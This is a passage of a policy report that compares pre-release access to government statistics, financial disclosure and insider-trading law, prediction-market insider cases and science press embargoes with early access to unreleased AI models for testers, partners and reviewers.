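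A harder problem was that some readers could profit without anyone breaking the embargo. News agencies could enter the figures into their systems during the lock-up and send them to trading firms at exactly 8:30, while everyone else was still waiting for a government web page to load. Bloomberg's *Audit advises change in release of jobless data* (2014) reported that the department's inspector general had suggested in January 2014 that the department consider abandoning lock-ups. The Bureau of Labor Statistics later explained that a head start of a few microseconds now gave automated traders a notable advantage.

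In February 2020 the department announced a ban on all electronic devices in the room, which would have left reporters with pen and paper. It then abolished the lock-up from 3 June. In its Federal Register notice (2020), the department complained that some news organisations were still advertising the advantage their clients got from the lock-up.

### What trading before a release can prove

Market data can reveal a leak only indirectly. If traders know a figure early, prices should start moving in the right direction before publication. Kurov, Sancetta and colleagues (2017), in *Price Drift before U.S. Macroeconomic News*, looked for this pattern around the time of 30 American releases between January 2008 and March 2014. They used second-by-second prices of futures (contracts to buy or sell at a later date) on shares and government bonds.

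Prices react mainly to what traders did not expect, so the study first measured the surprise in each release:

*S* = (*A* − *E*) / *σ*

Here *A* is the published figure, *E* is the median forecast and *σ* is the standard deviation of past differences between the two. If the median forecast was that prices would rise by 0.2%, the published figure was 0.4% and *σ* was 0.1 percentage points, the surprise would be 2.

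Twenty of the 30 releases moved markets, and for nine of these, prices began drifting in the right direction about 30 minutes before publication. The drift made up about 40% of the total price movement. The researchers also asked the publishers how they handled their data. Drift was stronger when a publisher showed figures to journalists early, especially if it sent them electronically and simply asked the journalists not to share them. It was also stronger for publishers not covered by Directive No. 3, some of which sold early access to subscribers.

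This is suggestive, but a skilled trader can also predict a figure from private data or a better analysis of public data. Publishers with loose security may happen to produce figures that are easier to predict.

The British decision of 2017 allowed a better test because the same statistics continued under a different rule. In *Drift Begone!*, Kurov and colleagues studied how the pound moved against the dollar around ten British releases from 2012 to 2019. Before the change, the pound drifted ahead of three of the four ONS releases that moved it (inflation, industrial production and retail sales). On average, this drift made up 42% of the total movement. A typical surprise in retail sales moved the pound by about 0.22%, including 0.10% before publication. There was no drift before two private business surveys that also moved the pound but that nobody in government saw early.

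After July 2017, the drift in the ONS releases fell by about 94%, and the reaction at the moment of publication grew by 32%. The reaction to the private surveys shrank over the same period, so a general increase in the market's sensitivity to news cannot explain the result. The study also found no sign that the Brexit referendum caused the change.

Kurov and colleagues argue that it makes sense for people with 24 hours' notice to wait until the last 30 minutes to trade. A trader who buys a day early risks losing money on unrelated news, and unusual orders are easier to hide shortly before a release, when trading picks up.

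The study cannot identify a leaker, and it covers only 30 months after the change. The GDP figures also showed no significant drift, even though about 50 people saw them early. Leaks are still the best explanation for the overall pattern, because forecasters had no reason to get worse at forecasting in the month that ministers lost their early access.

In *Can information be locked up?*, Bernile, Hu and Tang (2016) tested the lock-up itself. They examined 126 interest-rate announcements by the US Federal Reserve between 1997 and 2013, along with 189 releases each for jobs, prices and GDP. They mainly looked at order imbalance rather than market prices. Order imbalance is (*B* − *S*) / (*B* + *S*), where *B* is the volume of trades started by buyers and *S* the volume started by sellers. If buyers start 60 units of trades and sellers start 40, the imbalance is 20%.

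In 25 cases the Federal Reserve's decision differed from market expectations by more than an eighth of a percentage point. In the half-hour before these surprises, while reporters were in the lock-up, the order imbalance in share futures leaned in the profitable direction by 8.4–9.4% more than before other announcements. There was nothing unusual in the half-hour before the lock-up. Bernile and colleagues estimated that informed traders made between $4.5 million and $210.5 million in total. The lower figure counts only the excess of orders on the profitable side, while the upper one assumes that an informed trader was on the right side of every trade.

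The timing suggests a leak from the lock-up but does not prove that a reporter was responsible. Bernile and colleagues note that someone inside the Federal Reserve could have traded during the same half-hour to make reporters look responsible. They found no official record of how long the Federal Reserve's lock-ups lasted, so they assumed 30 minutes. The Federal Reserve tightened its procedures in October 2013, according to Bloomberg (2014).

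One study found no informed trading during the lock-ups for jobs, prices or GDP figures, even though investigators had worried most about the Department of Labor's lock-up room. This is evidence against frequent, large leaks from that room, but it doesn't rule out a few small leaks or trades in private markets that the study did not cover.

### Mistakes in 2024 and a presidential post in 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics had three embarrassing failures in 2024, four years after the lock-up ended. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *BLS Reduced Risk of Improper Disclosure of Essential Economic Information* (2026) describes them in detail.

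On 15 May a contractor started the process for publishing inflation figures at 7:58 instead of 8:00. A block on automatic copying began only at 8:00, so the software put the data on the public website at 7:59, 31 minutes early. A firewall should have prevented this, but the software switched to another route when its usual one was closed. The bureau had not known that the new software could do this. Its testers had checked only what happened when staff followed the procedure correctly.

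Users from 72 internet service providers reached the data before 8:30. An employee noticed the problem at 8:19, but the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, did not hear about it until about 8:55, when the figures were officially public. McEntarfer said the government bond market had not moved noticeably that day, Mutikani reported for Reuters. The inspector general's timeline shows that staff took 20 minutes to identify the early release, although an outside review had put the early release at 32 minutes and concluded that staff identified it "immediately" (Swirsky, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Report on Procedures and Practices for the Equitable and Timely Provision*).

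The bureau planned to publish a closely watched revision of its jobs figures at 10:00 on 21 August, but technical problems delayed it until 10:34. Staff gave the numbers to people who phoned or emailed in the meantime, because an informal policy let them share figures once the scheduled time had passed. The bureau had rehearsed its response to a late release the day before.

In the third failure, an employee sent three emails in January and February explaining the methods behind the inflation data to groups of 19, 7 and 50 outsiders, whom the employee called "super users". The recipients worked for banks, investment firms and trading companies. The inspector general found no evidence that the emails had given them an advantage, but one email contained an inaccurate conclusion, and the public had not received the same explanations.

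Swirsky and colleagues attributed all three failures to human error, and the bureau found no dishonest motive. It has since blocked the early copying of files, allowed only federal employees to handle releases, and told staff to wait for an "all clear" before discussing new figures. All three failures began inside the bureau rather than with officials who had received pre-release access, so abolishing such access would not have prevented them. Anthropic's accidental publication of its plans for Mythos also began internally.

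The next breach came from President Trump, who had the most generous access. CBS News reported that he posted a chart of job growth on social media at 8:20 p.m. on 8 January 2026. The chart included December figures that the bureau was due to publish at 8:30 the next morning. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Posted Unpublished Jobs Data Early on Social Media* (2026), it showed that private employers had added 654,000 jobs "since January", which matched the official total. Trump told reporters, "When people give me things, I post them." The White House called the disclosure inadvertent and said it came after the President's usual briefing.

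Anyone could see the post, so this was fairer than a tip to one trader. But only readers who realised that the chart included unpublished data could use it to trade share futures overnight. An official told Fortune (2026) that the White House was reviewing its procedures for releasing economic data. Six weeks later, Trump blamed Democrats for weak GDP growth about half an hour before the figures came out, according to the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group.

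Directive No. 3 sets no penalty for either kind of disclosure. The Bureau of Economic Analysis can dismiss a junior statistician for misusing a figure, but no agency can discipline the President. AI developers similarly have little power over a government that leaks.

### Which lessons apply to AI models?

Both countries shortened access over time. A shorter window leaves fewer opportunities for a leak, but the price studies suggest that the last half-hour before a release may be the most valuable to a trader. Someone who gets into an unreleased AI model gains more with each extra day of use, so developers may benefit more from short windows than statistics agencies do. But testers and defenders need weeks, while a minister could read a page of figures in minutes.

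The British lists let the public see who had early access, so critics could argue about whether each office needed it. The lists did not prevent leaks or stop the number of recipients from growing. The US government does not disclose which trusted partners it clears for frontier models. British officials published job titles and organisations instead of personal names, which gives less help to anyone looking for an individual to bribe or hack.

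Ending early access was also the most informative test of how much recipients leaked. A survey of recipients could not have shown this, and years of argument had not settled it. An AI developer could try something similar by withdrawing early access from reviewers or commercial customers for a few launches, but the result would be hard to interpret. The ONS publishes the same statistics every month, while a developer releases only a few major models a year, and each attracts a different amount of interest.

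Abolishing early access makes much less sense for AI safety testers than for officials who see statistics before release. Statisticians had already checked the figures, and the officials had no part in improving them. The 2008 order barred officials from changing a statistic's content, except to point out a numerical or typographical error. An AI developer may need outsiders to find dangers its own staff missed, and it can still delay the model or repair its safeguards in response. Ending all outside access would prevent some leaks, but the developer would also lose those warnings.

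The exceptions the ONS kept are a closer guide to early access for AI models. Treasury staff who helped produce the figures and Bank of England officials who had to make a decision before publication could still see them early. Safety testers resemble the first group, and defenders who must patch software before attackers get a similar model resemble the second. A company that wants a new model early to improve its own products fits less easily into either group.

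## How do financial markets treat people who know first?

Much of the information that moves a share price comes from the company itself, which has many ordinary reasons to share it early, for example with its lawyers, its bank or an investor it hopes will buy new shares. Financial law allows much of this sharing. It mainly restricts what the recipients do with the information, and they usually can't trade until it is public.

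### Telling some investors first

In the late 1990s, some American companies warned favoured analysts and large investors about their results before telling everyone else. Those who heard early could make a profit or avoid a loss at other investors' expense. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, responded with Regulation FD, short for "fair disclosure", and set out the rule and its reasons in *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000).

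The regulation concerns material nonpublic information. Information is material if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important, and nonpublic if investors in general cannot get it. When a public company deliberately gives such information to brokers, investment advisers, funds or shareholders who are likely to trade on it, it must publish the information at the same time. If the disclosure was accidental, the company must publish the information within 24 hours of a senior official learning of the disclosure, or by the start of the next day's trading on the New York Stock Exchange, whichever is later.

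The proposal drew nearly 6,000 letters, mostly from individual investors who supported it. Other commenters warned that companies would stop talking to outsiders for fear of breaking the rule. The SEC therefore narrowed the rule so that companies could still speak freely to customers, suppliers, government agencies and the press. A company can also share information with anyone who expressly agrees to keep it confidential.

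These exceptions cover most early access to AI models. Google could show an unreleased model to a customer, a safety institute or even a hedge fund that had signed a confidentiality agreement, without publishing anything. A developer with no publicly traded shares would generally fall outside the regulation.

The SEC also worried about analysts' independence. It had seen reports that companies shut analysts out of calls and meetings after they published negative views, which gave other analysts a reason to write favorably. AI evaluators who depend on a developer for access to its next model face similar pressure, but Regulation FD doesn't protect them.

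### Sounding out investors

European law has a detailed procedure for giving a few people valuable information without letting them profit from it. For example, a company considering a sale of new shares may want to ask several funds what they would pay. The funds then learn that a sale may be coming, which is valuable information because a large sale of new shares often lowers the price. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation (amended text, EUR-Lex, 2024) calls such a conversation a market sounding.

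The procedure applies when the sounding involves inside information. This is information that is precise, has not been made public, relates directly or indirectly to a company or its securities, and would probably have a significant effect on their price. The company, or a bank acting for it, goes through these steps:

1. It considers whether the conversation will reveal inside information, and writes down its conclusion and reasons.
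2. It asks the investor to consent to receiving inside information. An investor that wants to remain free to trade can refuse.
3. It tells the investor not to trade in the securities concerned, not to cancel or change existing orders for them, and to keep the information confidential.
4. It records what it told each person and when, keeps the record for at least five years, and gives it to the regulator on request.
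5. When the information stops being inside information, for instance because the company has dropped its plan, it tells the investor as soon as possible. The investor can then trade again.

Investors must also judge for themselves whether they hold inside information, rather than rely only on what the company tells them. Since the 2024 amendments, the consent, warnings and record of recipients have been optional in the EU. A company that follows these steps is protected against accusations of unlawful disclosure. It also no longer has to release investors individually once the news is public. The British version, *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), had neither change as of May 2024.

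The company keeps a separate insider list of people who work for it and have access to inside information, including outside advisers and accountants. The list gives each person's identity, the reason for their access, and the date and time it began. The company must take reasonable steps to have everyone on the list acknowledge their duties in writing.

An AI developer could copy most of this procedure for its early testers. The biggest difference is the last step, which gives investors a clear end to their restrictions. Under the agreements OpenAI has published, some of what evaluators learn stays confidential long after the model's release.

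European law also limits how long a listed company can keep inside information secret. The company must publish it as soon as possible, unless a delay protects the company's legitimate interests, is unlikely to mislead the public, and keeps the information confidential. If an accurate rumour shows that the information has leaked, the company must publish it. After the leak in March 2026, Anthropic chose to confirm that it was testing Mythos, but a company listed in the EU might have been required to do so.

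### A two-second head start

Regulation FD does not cover private organisations that sell market-moving economic data, and one of them, the news and data company Thomson Reuters, openly sold early access. From 2007 it paid the University of Michigan over $1 million a year to distribute the university's Index of Consumer Sentiment, which often moves share prices. The index is based on a survey of American households about their finances and the economy. Thomson Reuters sent the figure to a few high-speed traders at 9:54:58 and to its other clients at 9:55:00. About a dozen firms reportedly paid more than $6,000 a month each for the extra two seconds. Thomson Reuters suspended the arrangement in July 2013 under pressure from New York's attorney general.

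In *Early peek advantage*, Hu, Pan and Wang (2017) examined trading in futures on the S&P 500 share index around 54 of these releases, from January 2009 to June 2013. In the first second of the head start, traders exchanged an average of 2,855 contracts, compared with 87 a second at quiet times. Prices fell by 0.10% in that second when the news was bad and rose by 0.07% when it was good. More than 85% of this movement happened within 200 milliseconds, and prices had finished adjusting by the time other clients received the figure.

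To test whether the head start caused this speed, Hu and colleagues compared the Michigan index with a survey of non-manufacturing companies that everyone received at once. They measured how far prices kept moving in the four seconds after the first second of trading on the news. The table gives the average movement in basis points (hundredths of a percent) for a typical surprise (one standard deviation).

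| Survey | During the early sale | After it ended | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan index | −0.44 | 0.87 | +1.31 |
| Non-manufacturing survey | 3.07 | 1.19 | −1.88 |

Without the head start, prices took longer to absorb the Michigan figure, while they settled faster after the comparison survey. The difference between the two changes, 1.31 − (−1.88) = 3.19 basis points, was statistically significant. Hu and colleagues concluded that the head start had made the market more efficient because the fast traders competed so fiercely that they used up their advantage before anyone else got the figure. However, more than half of the difference comes from the comparison survey's change, which was not statistically significant by itself.

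The fast traders' gains are harder to estimate. Hu and colleagues calculated that the whole group could make at most an estimated $21,208 per release by trading against outdated orders that other investors had left in the futures market. But at $6,000 a month each, a dozen firms would have paid a total of $72,000 a month, so they presumably expected to profit in other ways too.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Tiered Information Disclosure*, studied individual shares using data that identified high-speed traders. They calculated a profit of $41,637 in a sample of 118 shares and extrapolated this to about $2.5 million for 26 trading firms across the more than 7,000 shares on two exchanges. That estimate is roughly the sample's average profit per company, about $353, multiplied by 7,000. It is probably too high, because over 97% of the profit came from the 40 large companies in the sample,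 and large companies are likely to be a smaller part of the whole market. Still, the sample shows that some of the gains came from outside the futures market.

Hu and colleagues' reassuring conclusion also depends on other investors knowing about the head start, so they can avoid trading during those two seconds. High-speed traders knew about it from Thomson Reuters' marketing, but it got little public attention until June 2013.

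Early knowledge of an AI model is more useful to a trader than early knowledge of the Michigan figure, because the recipients have it for weeks and need to interpret a complicated product instead of a single number. A closer comparison may be company filings that the SEC accidentally sent to a small group of investors before publication. Jackson, Jiang and Mitts found in *How Quickly Do Markets Learn* that these investors took minutes, not seconds, to work the information into prices. The speed of their trading depended more on the publication delay they could expect than on the actual delay, which suggests that they paced themselves. If only a few people know what an unreleased model can do, they have little reason to hurry, and other investors could trade at the wrong prices for much longer.

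### Stolen press releases

Information can also leak from a firm that many companies use to publish their news. In August 2015, US prosecutors charged nine people over the theft of unpublished press releases from the newswires Marketwired, PR Newswire and Business Wire. Companies sent their results to these services in advance for distribution at a set time. According to the charges, hackers in Ukraine copied about 150,000 releases over five years. Traders gave the hackers lists of companies that interested them, then bought or sold shares in the hours before publication. Prosecutors put the profits at about $30 million. In a parallel civil case against 32 defendants, the SEC estimated over $100 million.

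Even perfect insider lists would not have protected the companies' secrets, because the thieves did not need to enter the companies' own systems. A newswire was also a better target than any one company because it held hundreds of companies' results. AI developers have a similar weakness in the contractors they share. The group that reached Mythos Preview in April 2026 got in through a vendor, using details from a breach at another supplier. Nobody has publicly accused that group of trading on what it saw.

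### What news of a model is worth

News about an AI model can move the shares of companies that had no part in building it. On 27 March 2026, the day after Fortune reported on the Mythos files that Anthropic had left open to the public, American cybersecurity shares fell sharply. Sharecast News (2026) gave these falls as of 15:15 GMT, during the trading day:

| Company | Fall in share price |
|---|---|
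| Tenable | 8.3% |
| Netskope | 6.3% |
| Zscaler | 5.6% |
| Palo Alto Networks | 5.5% |
| CrowdStrike | 5.4% |

Sharecast News attributed the falls to the leak. The figures are not closing prices, and other news may have contributed, but the pattern fits the explanation. Tenable helps companies find weaknesses in their software, which is what investors feared Mythos would do better. The bank Berenberg said the news was "not positive" for companies like Tenable but considered the sell-off across the wider industry harsh. It estimated that tools that help developers write secure code made up only about 1.2% of the cybersecurity market, and it expected the model to bring incremental advances. Berenberg underestimated the model, which the first Glasswing partners used to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. But it may have been right about the shares, since CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks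 soon joined Glasswing and could use Mythos themselves.

Someone who had read the files a day earlier could have profited by selling short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later. A short sale of $100,000 of Tenable shares just before the fall would have made about $8,300 before costs. No such trade is publicly known.

People can also bet directly on a launch through prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract on a model's release this week costs 60 cents, someone who knows the launch is on Thursday can make 40 cents per contract.

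The first confirmed case at a large technology company was at OpenAI, which fired an employee who "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets", according to a February 2026 Wired report extracted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades, so the amount involved is unknown.

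The other evidence is circumstantial. Polymarket publishes trades without the account holders' names. The data company Unusual Whales searched bets about OpenAI since March 2023 and flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspicious, based on factors such as the account's age, its trading history and the size of the bet. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the correct outcome. Their profit depends on the price they paid. At an average of 80 cents per contract, for example, it would have been about $77,000.

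In December 2025, a few accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. It released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 in total, The Information reported.

Thirteen new accounts probably didn't make the same large bet by chance, but one person could own them all, and that person might have learned the date from a partner, a journalist or a clue in public software. It would also help to know how many new accounts lost large bets on other launches, since a search for suspicious winners would miss them. The evidence doesn't show that an evaluator or trusted partner was the source.

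### Who may trade on what a model can do?

Suppose an evaluator finds that an unreleased model is much better than existing products at finding software flaws, and shorts a security company's shares. EU law could apply to this trade if the shares are traded on an EU market. It covers anyone who gets inside information through their work, and anyone else who has such information and knows, or ought to know, that it is inside information. So it would matter little whether the trader was the evaluator, a contractor or a contractor's friend, or whether any of them had signed an agreement.

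Prosecutors would still have to show that the information was precise enough to suggest how the shares might react. One good test result might not meet that standard, but a draft announcement describing a model as far ahead of all others in cyber capabilities might, given what happened on 27 March.

US law depends more on duties and deception. Under the misappropriation theory, a person commits fraud by trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. The SEC's 2000 release states that this can apply to people who expressly agree to keep a company's information confidential. It also treats someone as trading on information if they were aware of it when they traded, with exceptions for trades planned beforehand.

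Someone who promises to keep information secret has not necessarily promised not to trade on it. In 2009 a federal judge in Texas dismissed the SEC's case against the investor Mark Cuban for this reason, and an appeals court revived the case without deciding whether the judge was right on this point. The argument would be weaker for OpenAI's evaluators, because the company's published terms let them use confidential information only for their work for OpenAI. A friend who traded on an evaluator's tip, and who had signed nothing, would be harder to prosecute. The government would generally have to prove that the evaluator had passed on the information improperly for some personal benefit, and that the friend knew it.

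It is also unclear how closely the information must relate to the shares. In 2024 a California jury found a drug company's executive liable for buying options in a similar company after learning that his own employer was about to be sold. A case about an AI model and a security company would extend this reasoning further, since the model's developer and the security company may not be in the same business.

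A trusted partner may have to stop information from passing between its own staff. JPMorganChase joined Glasswing to secure its software, but it also trades shares on a very large scale. EU law does not assume that a company used inside information just because someone there had it. This protection applies only if the company had effective internal barriers, so that neither the person who decided on the trade nor anyone who may have influenced them had the information, and if it did not encourage the trade. A bank's security team could therefore test a model while its traders continued to trade, provided the team did not share its results.

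These rules concern what people know about a model, so they generally do not stop a fund with early access from using the model to analyse public documents and choose better investments. The SEC has long accepted that analysts may profit from skill, and the model's conclusions would not be inside information merely because few people could use the model.

The law on prediction markets is less settled, and the main test so far is a case against a Google engineer. On 27 May 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York unsealed charges of commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering against Michele Spagnuolo, who is based in Switzerland. The office alleged in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that he made more than $1.2 million on Polymarket under the name "AlphaRaccoon". He allegedly used Google's internal search data to bet on who would top its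 annual search rankings, according to Sidley's *Prediction Market "Insider Trading" Revisited* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that he placed new bets as the data changed. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US derivatives markets, filed a civil complaint the same day.

Jay Clayton, the US attorney in charge, said the case reinforced the message that "corporate insiders cannot use confidential business information to turn a profit". In September Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges. According to the Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), they made three arguments:

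- The bets were ordinary gambling, not swaps (a type of financial contract that the commodities law covers). Otherwise, they argued, even a charity raffle could count as a financial instrument.
- The United States had no authority over a foreigner betting from Zurich on a platform that was closed to Americans.
- The search data had no commercial value to Google.

The first two arguments would apply equally to many bets on AI launches, particularly those placed by foreign contractors and testers. The third would probably be weaker, because a launch date matters to a developer's rivals and customers. Todd Phillips, an expert on financial regulation, expects the dispute over whether such bets are swaps to reach the Supreme Court.

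About a month before the Google case, prosecutors charged a US Army master sergeant with using classified information about a military operation, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Engineer Charged With Insider Trading on Polymarket* (2026). A government official who tests secret models would be in a similar position. An outside evaluator is more like an auditor, who also sees a client's confidential information to check its claims. Tupikova (2026) wrote in *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* that a KPMG employee reportedly faced charges in September over bets on companies that the accounting firm audited.

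The platforms have changed their attitude too. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, once praised the site for giving people a "financial incentive to divulge information to the market", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. By June 2026, prediction markets were racing to curb insider trading, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026). Kalshi, which says it bans insider trading, had excluded two people for it in February: a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast and a former candidate for governor of California. Platforms can exclude people without waiting for the courts to decide what a swap is, but they first have to work out who is behind an account and what that person knew.

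Employers know more about who had access to a secret. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, urges companies to check that their confidentiality and trading policies cover bets on events. OpenAI's policy for employees already covers them. Its published terms for outside evaluators do not mention betting, though their limits on using confidential information would presumably forbid it.

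## What do press embargoes do to the independence of reporters and reviewers?

Reporters who receive news under embargo cannot publish it until a set time. Science reporters have worked this way since the 1920s, and AI developers now make similar agreements with the journalists, bloggers and programmers who try new models before launch. An embargo can influence what reporters cover, whom they consult and how willing they are to annoy a source, though it seldom dictates what they write.

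### How a journal embargo works

Many journals distribute embargoed news through EurekAlert!, a website run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). Registered reporters can read a press release up to two weeks before the embargo ends, unless the journal sets a shorter limit (EurekAlert!, 2018). The *Science* journals allow four days. In a 2017 survey of reporters who use the site, most considered five days best.

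Journals restrict who can see embargoed papers. PLOS's *Embargo Policy* admits journalists who write for publications registered with EurekAlert!, and sometimes science bloggers "of good standing". An archived policy of PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, excludes suppliers of financial advice, presumably because their clients could trade on the news. The PNAS policy also bars reporters from sharing a paper within their newsroom, but lets them show it to experts in the field for comment. A reporter can therefore learn that an experiment is weak before writing about it.

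The usual penalty for breaking an embargo is loss of access. The Council of Science Editors' *2.6 Responsibilities to the Media* advises journals to inform the reporter's news organisation, and says they may refuse to give the reporter embargoed material in future. The journalist Ivan Oransky records such cases on the blog Embargo Watch. One post, *We asked them to honor our embargo, but they chose not to*, reports that the American College of Cardiology barred Reuters from its next annual meeting. Accidental breaches can also bring penalties. Philipp Hummel, an editor at the German newspaper *Die Welt*, had followed the rules for six years when he mistakenly published a piece too soon in July 2016. AAAS put him on "parole" for 90 days, he told Vence in *Q&A*.

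A breach often ends the embargo for everyone. When the UK Press Association ran an early story about a possible endometriosis drug, PNAS lifted the embargo for other reporters. But Oransky (2011) complained in *Embargoes* that many journals and societies are reluctant to lift an embargo after a breach, even when doing so would let other reporters correct a mistaken story.

### Do embargoes improve reporting?

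Reporters originally asked for embargoes. Physics World's *Mind the hack* traces the system to science editors who demanded advance copies of papers so that they could understand difficult ideas. If everyone publishes at the same moment, a reporter can spend three days phoning experts without losing the story to a faster rival. Reporters around the world also get an equal start.

Vincent Kiernan, a science journalist, is the best-known critic of embargoes. In *Embargoed Science* (2006), he surveyed 25 American daily newspapers, interviewed reporters and concluded that embargoes encourage "pack journalism". In an essay adapted from the book and published by the American Physical Society, Kiernan argued that the weekly supply of papers leaves reporters little time to investigate fraud or the mistreatment of research subjects. He also argued that simultaneous stories make each paper look like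 a breakthrough, while later studies that play down the finding get much less attention.

Kiernan told WNYC Studios' *Embargoed Science* that reporters follow 30 or 40 journals out of thousands, and largely ignore good geophysics journals that have no embargo. This suggests that embargoes steer coverage, but geophysics may also interest newspaper readers less than medicine does. Reporters might favour *Nature* and *The New England Journal of Medicine* even without early copies, because news editors know the names and expect important papers from them.

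Kiernan also doubts that embargoes make stories more accurate. Reporters cover Supreme Court decisions and tax bills without them, and Peter Wrobel of *Nature* conceded that most science stories take less than three days to write. That is a better argument for short embargoes than for none. Oransky warned that embargoes can also be too short. Some last less than a day, and one medical journal's lasted less than an hour, which is hardly enough time to find an expert.

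Kiernan would abolish embargoes and let scientists and reporters discuss a paper as soon as it has passed peer review. Oransky wanted more modest changes, such as clear reasons for each policy and no embargoes on material that is already public. Some scientific societies had posted conference abstracts online for anyone to read while threatening to punish reporters who wrote about them. The American Thoracic Society and two other societies changed their policies after Embargo Watch publicised them.

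### Embargoes that forbid outside comment

Reporters under a close-hold embargo must wait to publish, and until then they also may not seek comment from anyone the source has not approved. They still get extra time, but they can't use it to check the claims with independent experts.

In September 2012, a team led by Gilles-Eric Séralini, a molecular biologist at the University of Caen, reported that rats fed a genetically modified maize for two years developed more tumours and died earlier than other rats. To see the paper in advance, reporters had to sign a confidentiality agreement that barred them from showing it to experts, according to Columbia Journalism Review. The Science Media Centre, which gathers scientists' reactions for British journalists, could find out only that the paper described harm to rodents that ate the maize. Outside experts quickly criticised the paper's design and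 statistics once they could read it (Zimmer 2012, *From Darwinius to GMOs*), but the first stories were already out. The journal later retracted the paper, and Séralini's team republished it.

Times Higher Education's *Shock troops check 'poor' GM study* reports that the terms came from a research group whose scientific council Séralini headed. The group's spokesman said that any published research needs an embargo, but an ordinary one would have delayed the stories just as long. The Sustainable Food Trust defended the terms, saying that a leak could do harm. Keeping experts from seeing a paper reduces the number of people who could leak it, but also excludes those most likely to notice its faults. Oransky called the arrangement "an outrageous abuse of the embargo system", according to Vice's *A Great Study on Science Mixing Terribly with PR Machines*.

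A close-hold embargo can mislead reporters even if the source believes its results. In 2014 the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics told about a dozen reporters that researchers had detected gravitational waves from the early universe. The reporters could talk only to scientists who had already seen the papers, and the approved list included theoreticians but no experimentalists. An experimentalist might have noticed that the signal came from cosmic dust.

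*How the FDA Manipulates the Media*, a 2016 Scientific American investigation by Charles Seife, a journalism professor at New York University, describes this case. Seife's main subject was the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which used a close-hold embargo for new rules on medical devices in January 2011. Health reporters objected, and that June the agency adopted a policy that let them consult outsiders who agreed to respect the embargo. But it kept holding close-hold briefings.

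In April 2014 the FDA invited reporters from more than a dozen large news organisations to hear about its proposed e-cigarette rules a day early. It left out Fox News, whose correspondent had asked for advance access and offered to honour any embargo. National Public Radio's reporter asked permission to seek reactions, was refused, and accepted the terms. When officials heard that someone was arranging to interview a member of Congress, they warned the whole group that anyone who broke the agreement would lose access to future briefings. The Associated Press's first story quoted only two people, both FDA officials.

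The public learned of the terms only from one sentence in *The New York Times*. An FDA press officer complained to the reporter, Sabrina Tavernise, about the "swipe" at the embargo, and Tavernise apologised. The exchange is unusually direct evidence of dependence, because she was apologising to a source for reporting something true.

The FDA said its embargoes gave reporters time to write accurately about complex matters, but an internal 2013 memo about arsenic in food proposed briefing key reporters early to "set the tone of the story from the outset", as Seife reported in Scientific American's *In Washington Speak, Censorship Is Called "Transparency"*. In January 2017 the agency admitted using close-hold embargoes and said it would no longer allow them. Outsiders would struggle to check whether it has stopped, because its press leadership had told staff to give reporters the terms verbally.

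### The break-in at EurekAlert!

Embargoes also depend on how securely journals' unpublished news is stored. On 9 September 2016, an attacker stole usernames and passwords from EurekAlert!, which held material from hundreds of institutions. Two days later, someone on Twitter offered Hummel embargoed press releases. He warned AAAS, although he was still on parole for his own mistake. The attacker made two releases public, according to SC Magazine's *EurekAlert news service attacked*. AAAS took the whole site offline on 13 September to protect the rest, according to its letter to users, reproduced in Dissent's *EurekAlert! goes offline following attack* (2016).

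IBTimes UK's *EurekAlert site down after 'serious breach' sees hackers leak embargoed studies* (2016) reported that AAAS rebuilt the system and moved about 300,000 archived releases to it. The section for reporters was still closed on 21 September. Very little leaked, but for almost two weeks one break-in disrupted a service that journals and reporters around the world relied on. The thefts from financial newswires exploited the same reliance on a shared service, and a shared site for AI announcements would have the same weakness. Punishing reporters who break embargoes does not prevent such break-ins.

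### Reviewing AI models on launch day

Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, publishes unusually full details of such arrangements. In summer 2025, OpenAI invited Willison and four other developers to its headquarters to try GPT-5. The conditions included a non-disclosure agreement, a waiver allowing OpenAI to release video of the event, and a couple of hours of paid time in front of a professional camera crew (Willison, 2026). Willison then used the model for two weeks and reviewed it on launch day, calling it "my new favorite model" but not a dramatic departure from earlier ones (Willison, 2025).

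Other companies' terms varied. Microsoft paid for Willison's flight, hotel and some dinners at an event where it previewed a coding tool. Nvidia lent or gave him a small AI computer and set an embargo date, but did not ask for any say over his review. In a disclosure policy, Willison (2025) promised not to write sponsored posts and described credibility as "one of my most valuable assets". Readers can allow for conflicts of interest they know about, and a reviewer who praises bad products may lose readers. But few readers can tell how many other reviewers accepted similar terms without mentioning them.

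A journal usually gives early access to any reporter who meets its published criteria, while an AI developer can choose whomever it likes. In the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, one user asked how to get early access without being a Fortune 500 company or "famous person". Science journalism has had similar disputes. In 2016 the California Institute of Technology gave only a dozen reporters early access to evidence for a ninth planet, and the BBC's Pallab Ghosh complained that everyone else had no time to read the paper properly or find independent views.

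The choice of reviewers can tilt coverage even if none of them feels any pressure. Suppose that 90% of enthusiasts and 50% of sceptics would honestly praise a model. If the developer invites equal numbers of each, 70% of the reviews will be favourable. If it invites four enthusiasts for every sceptic, the figure rises to 82%.

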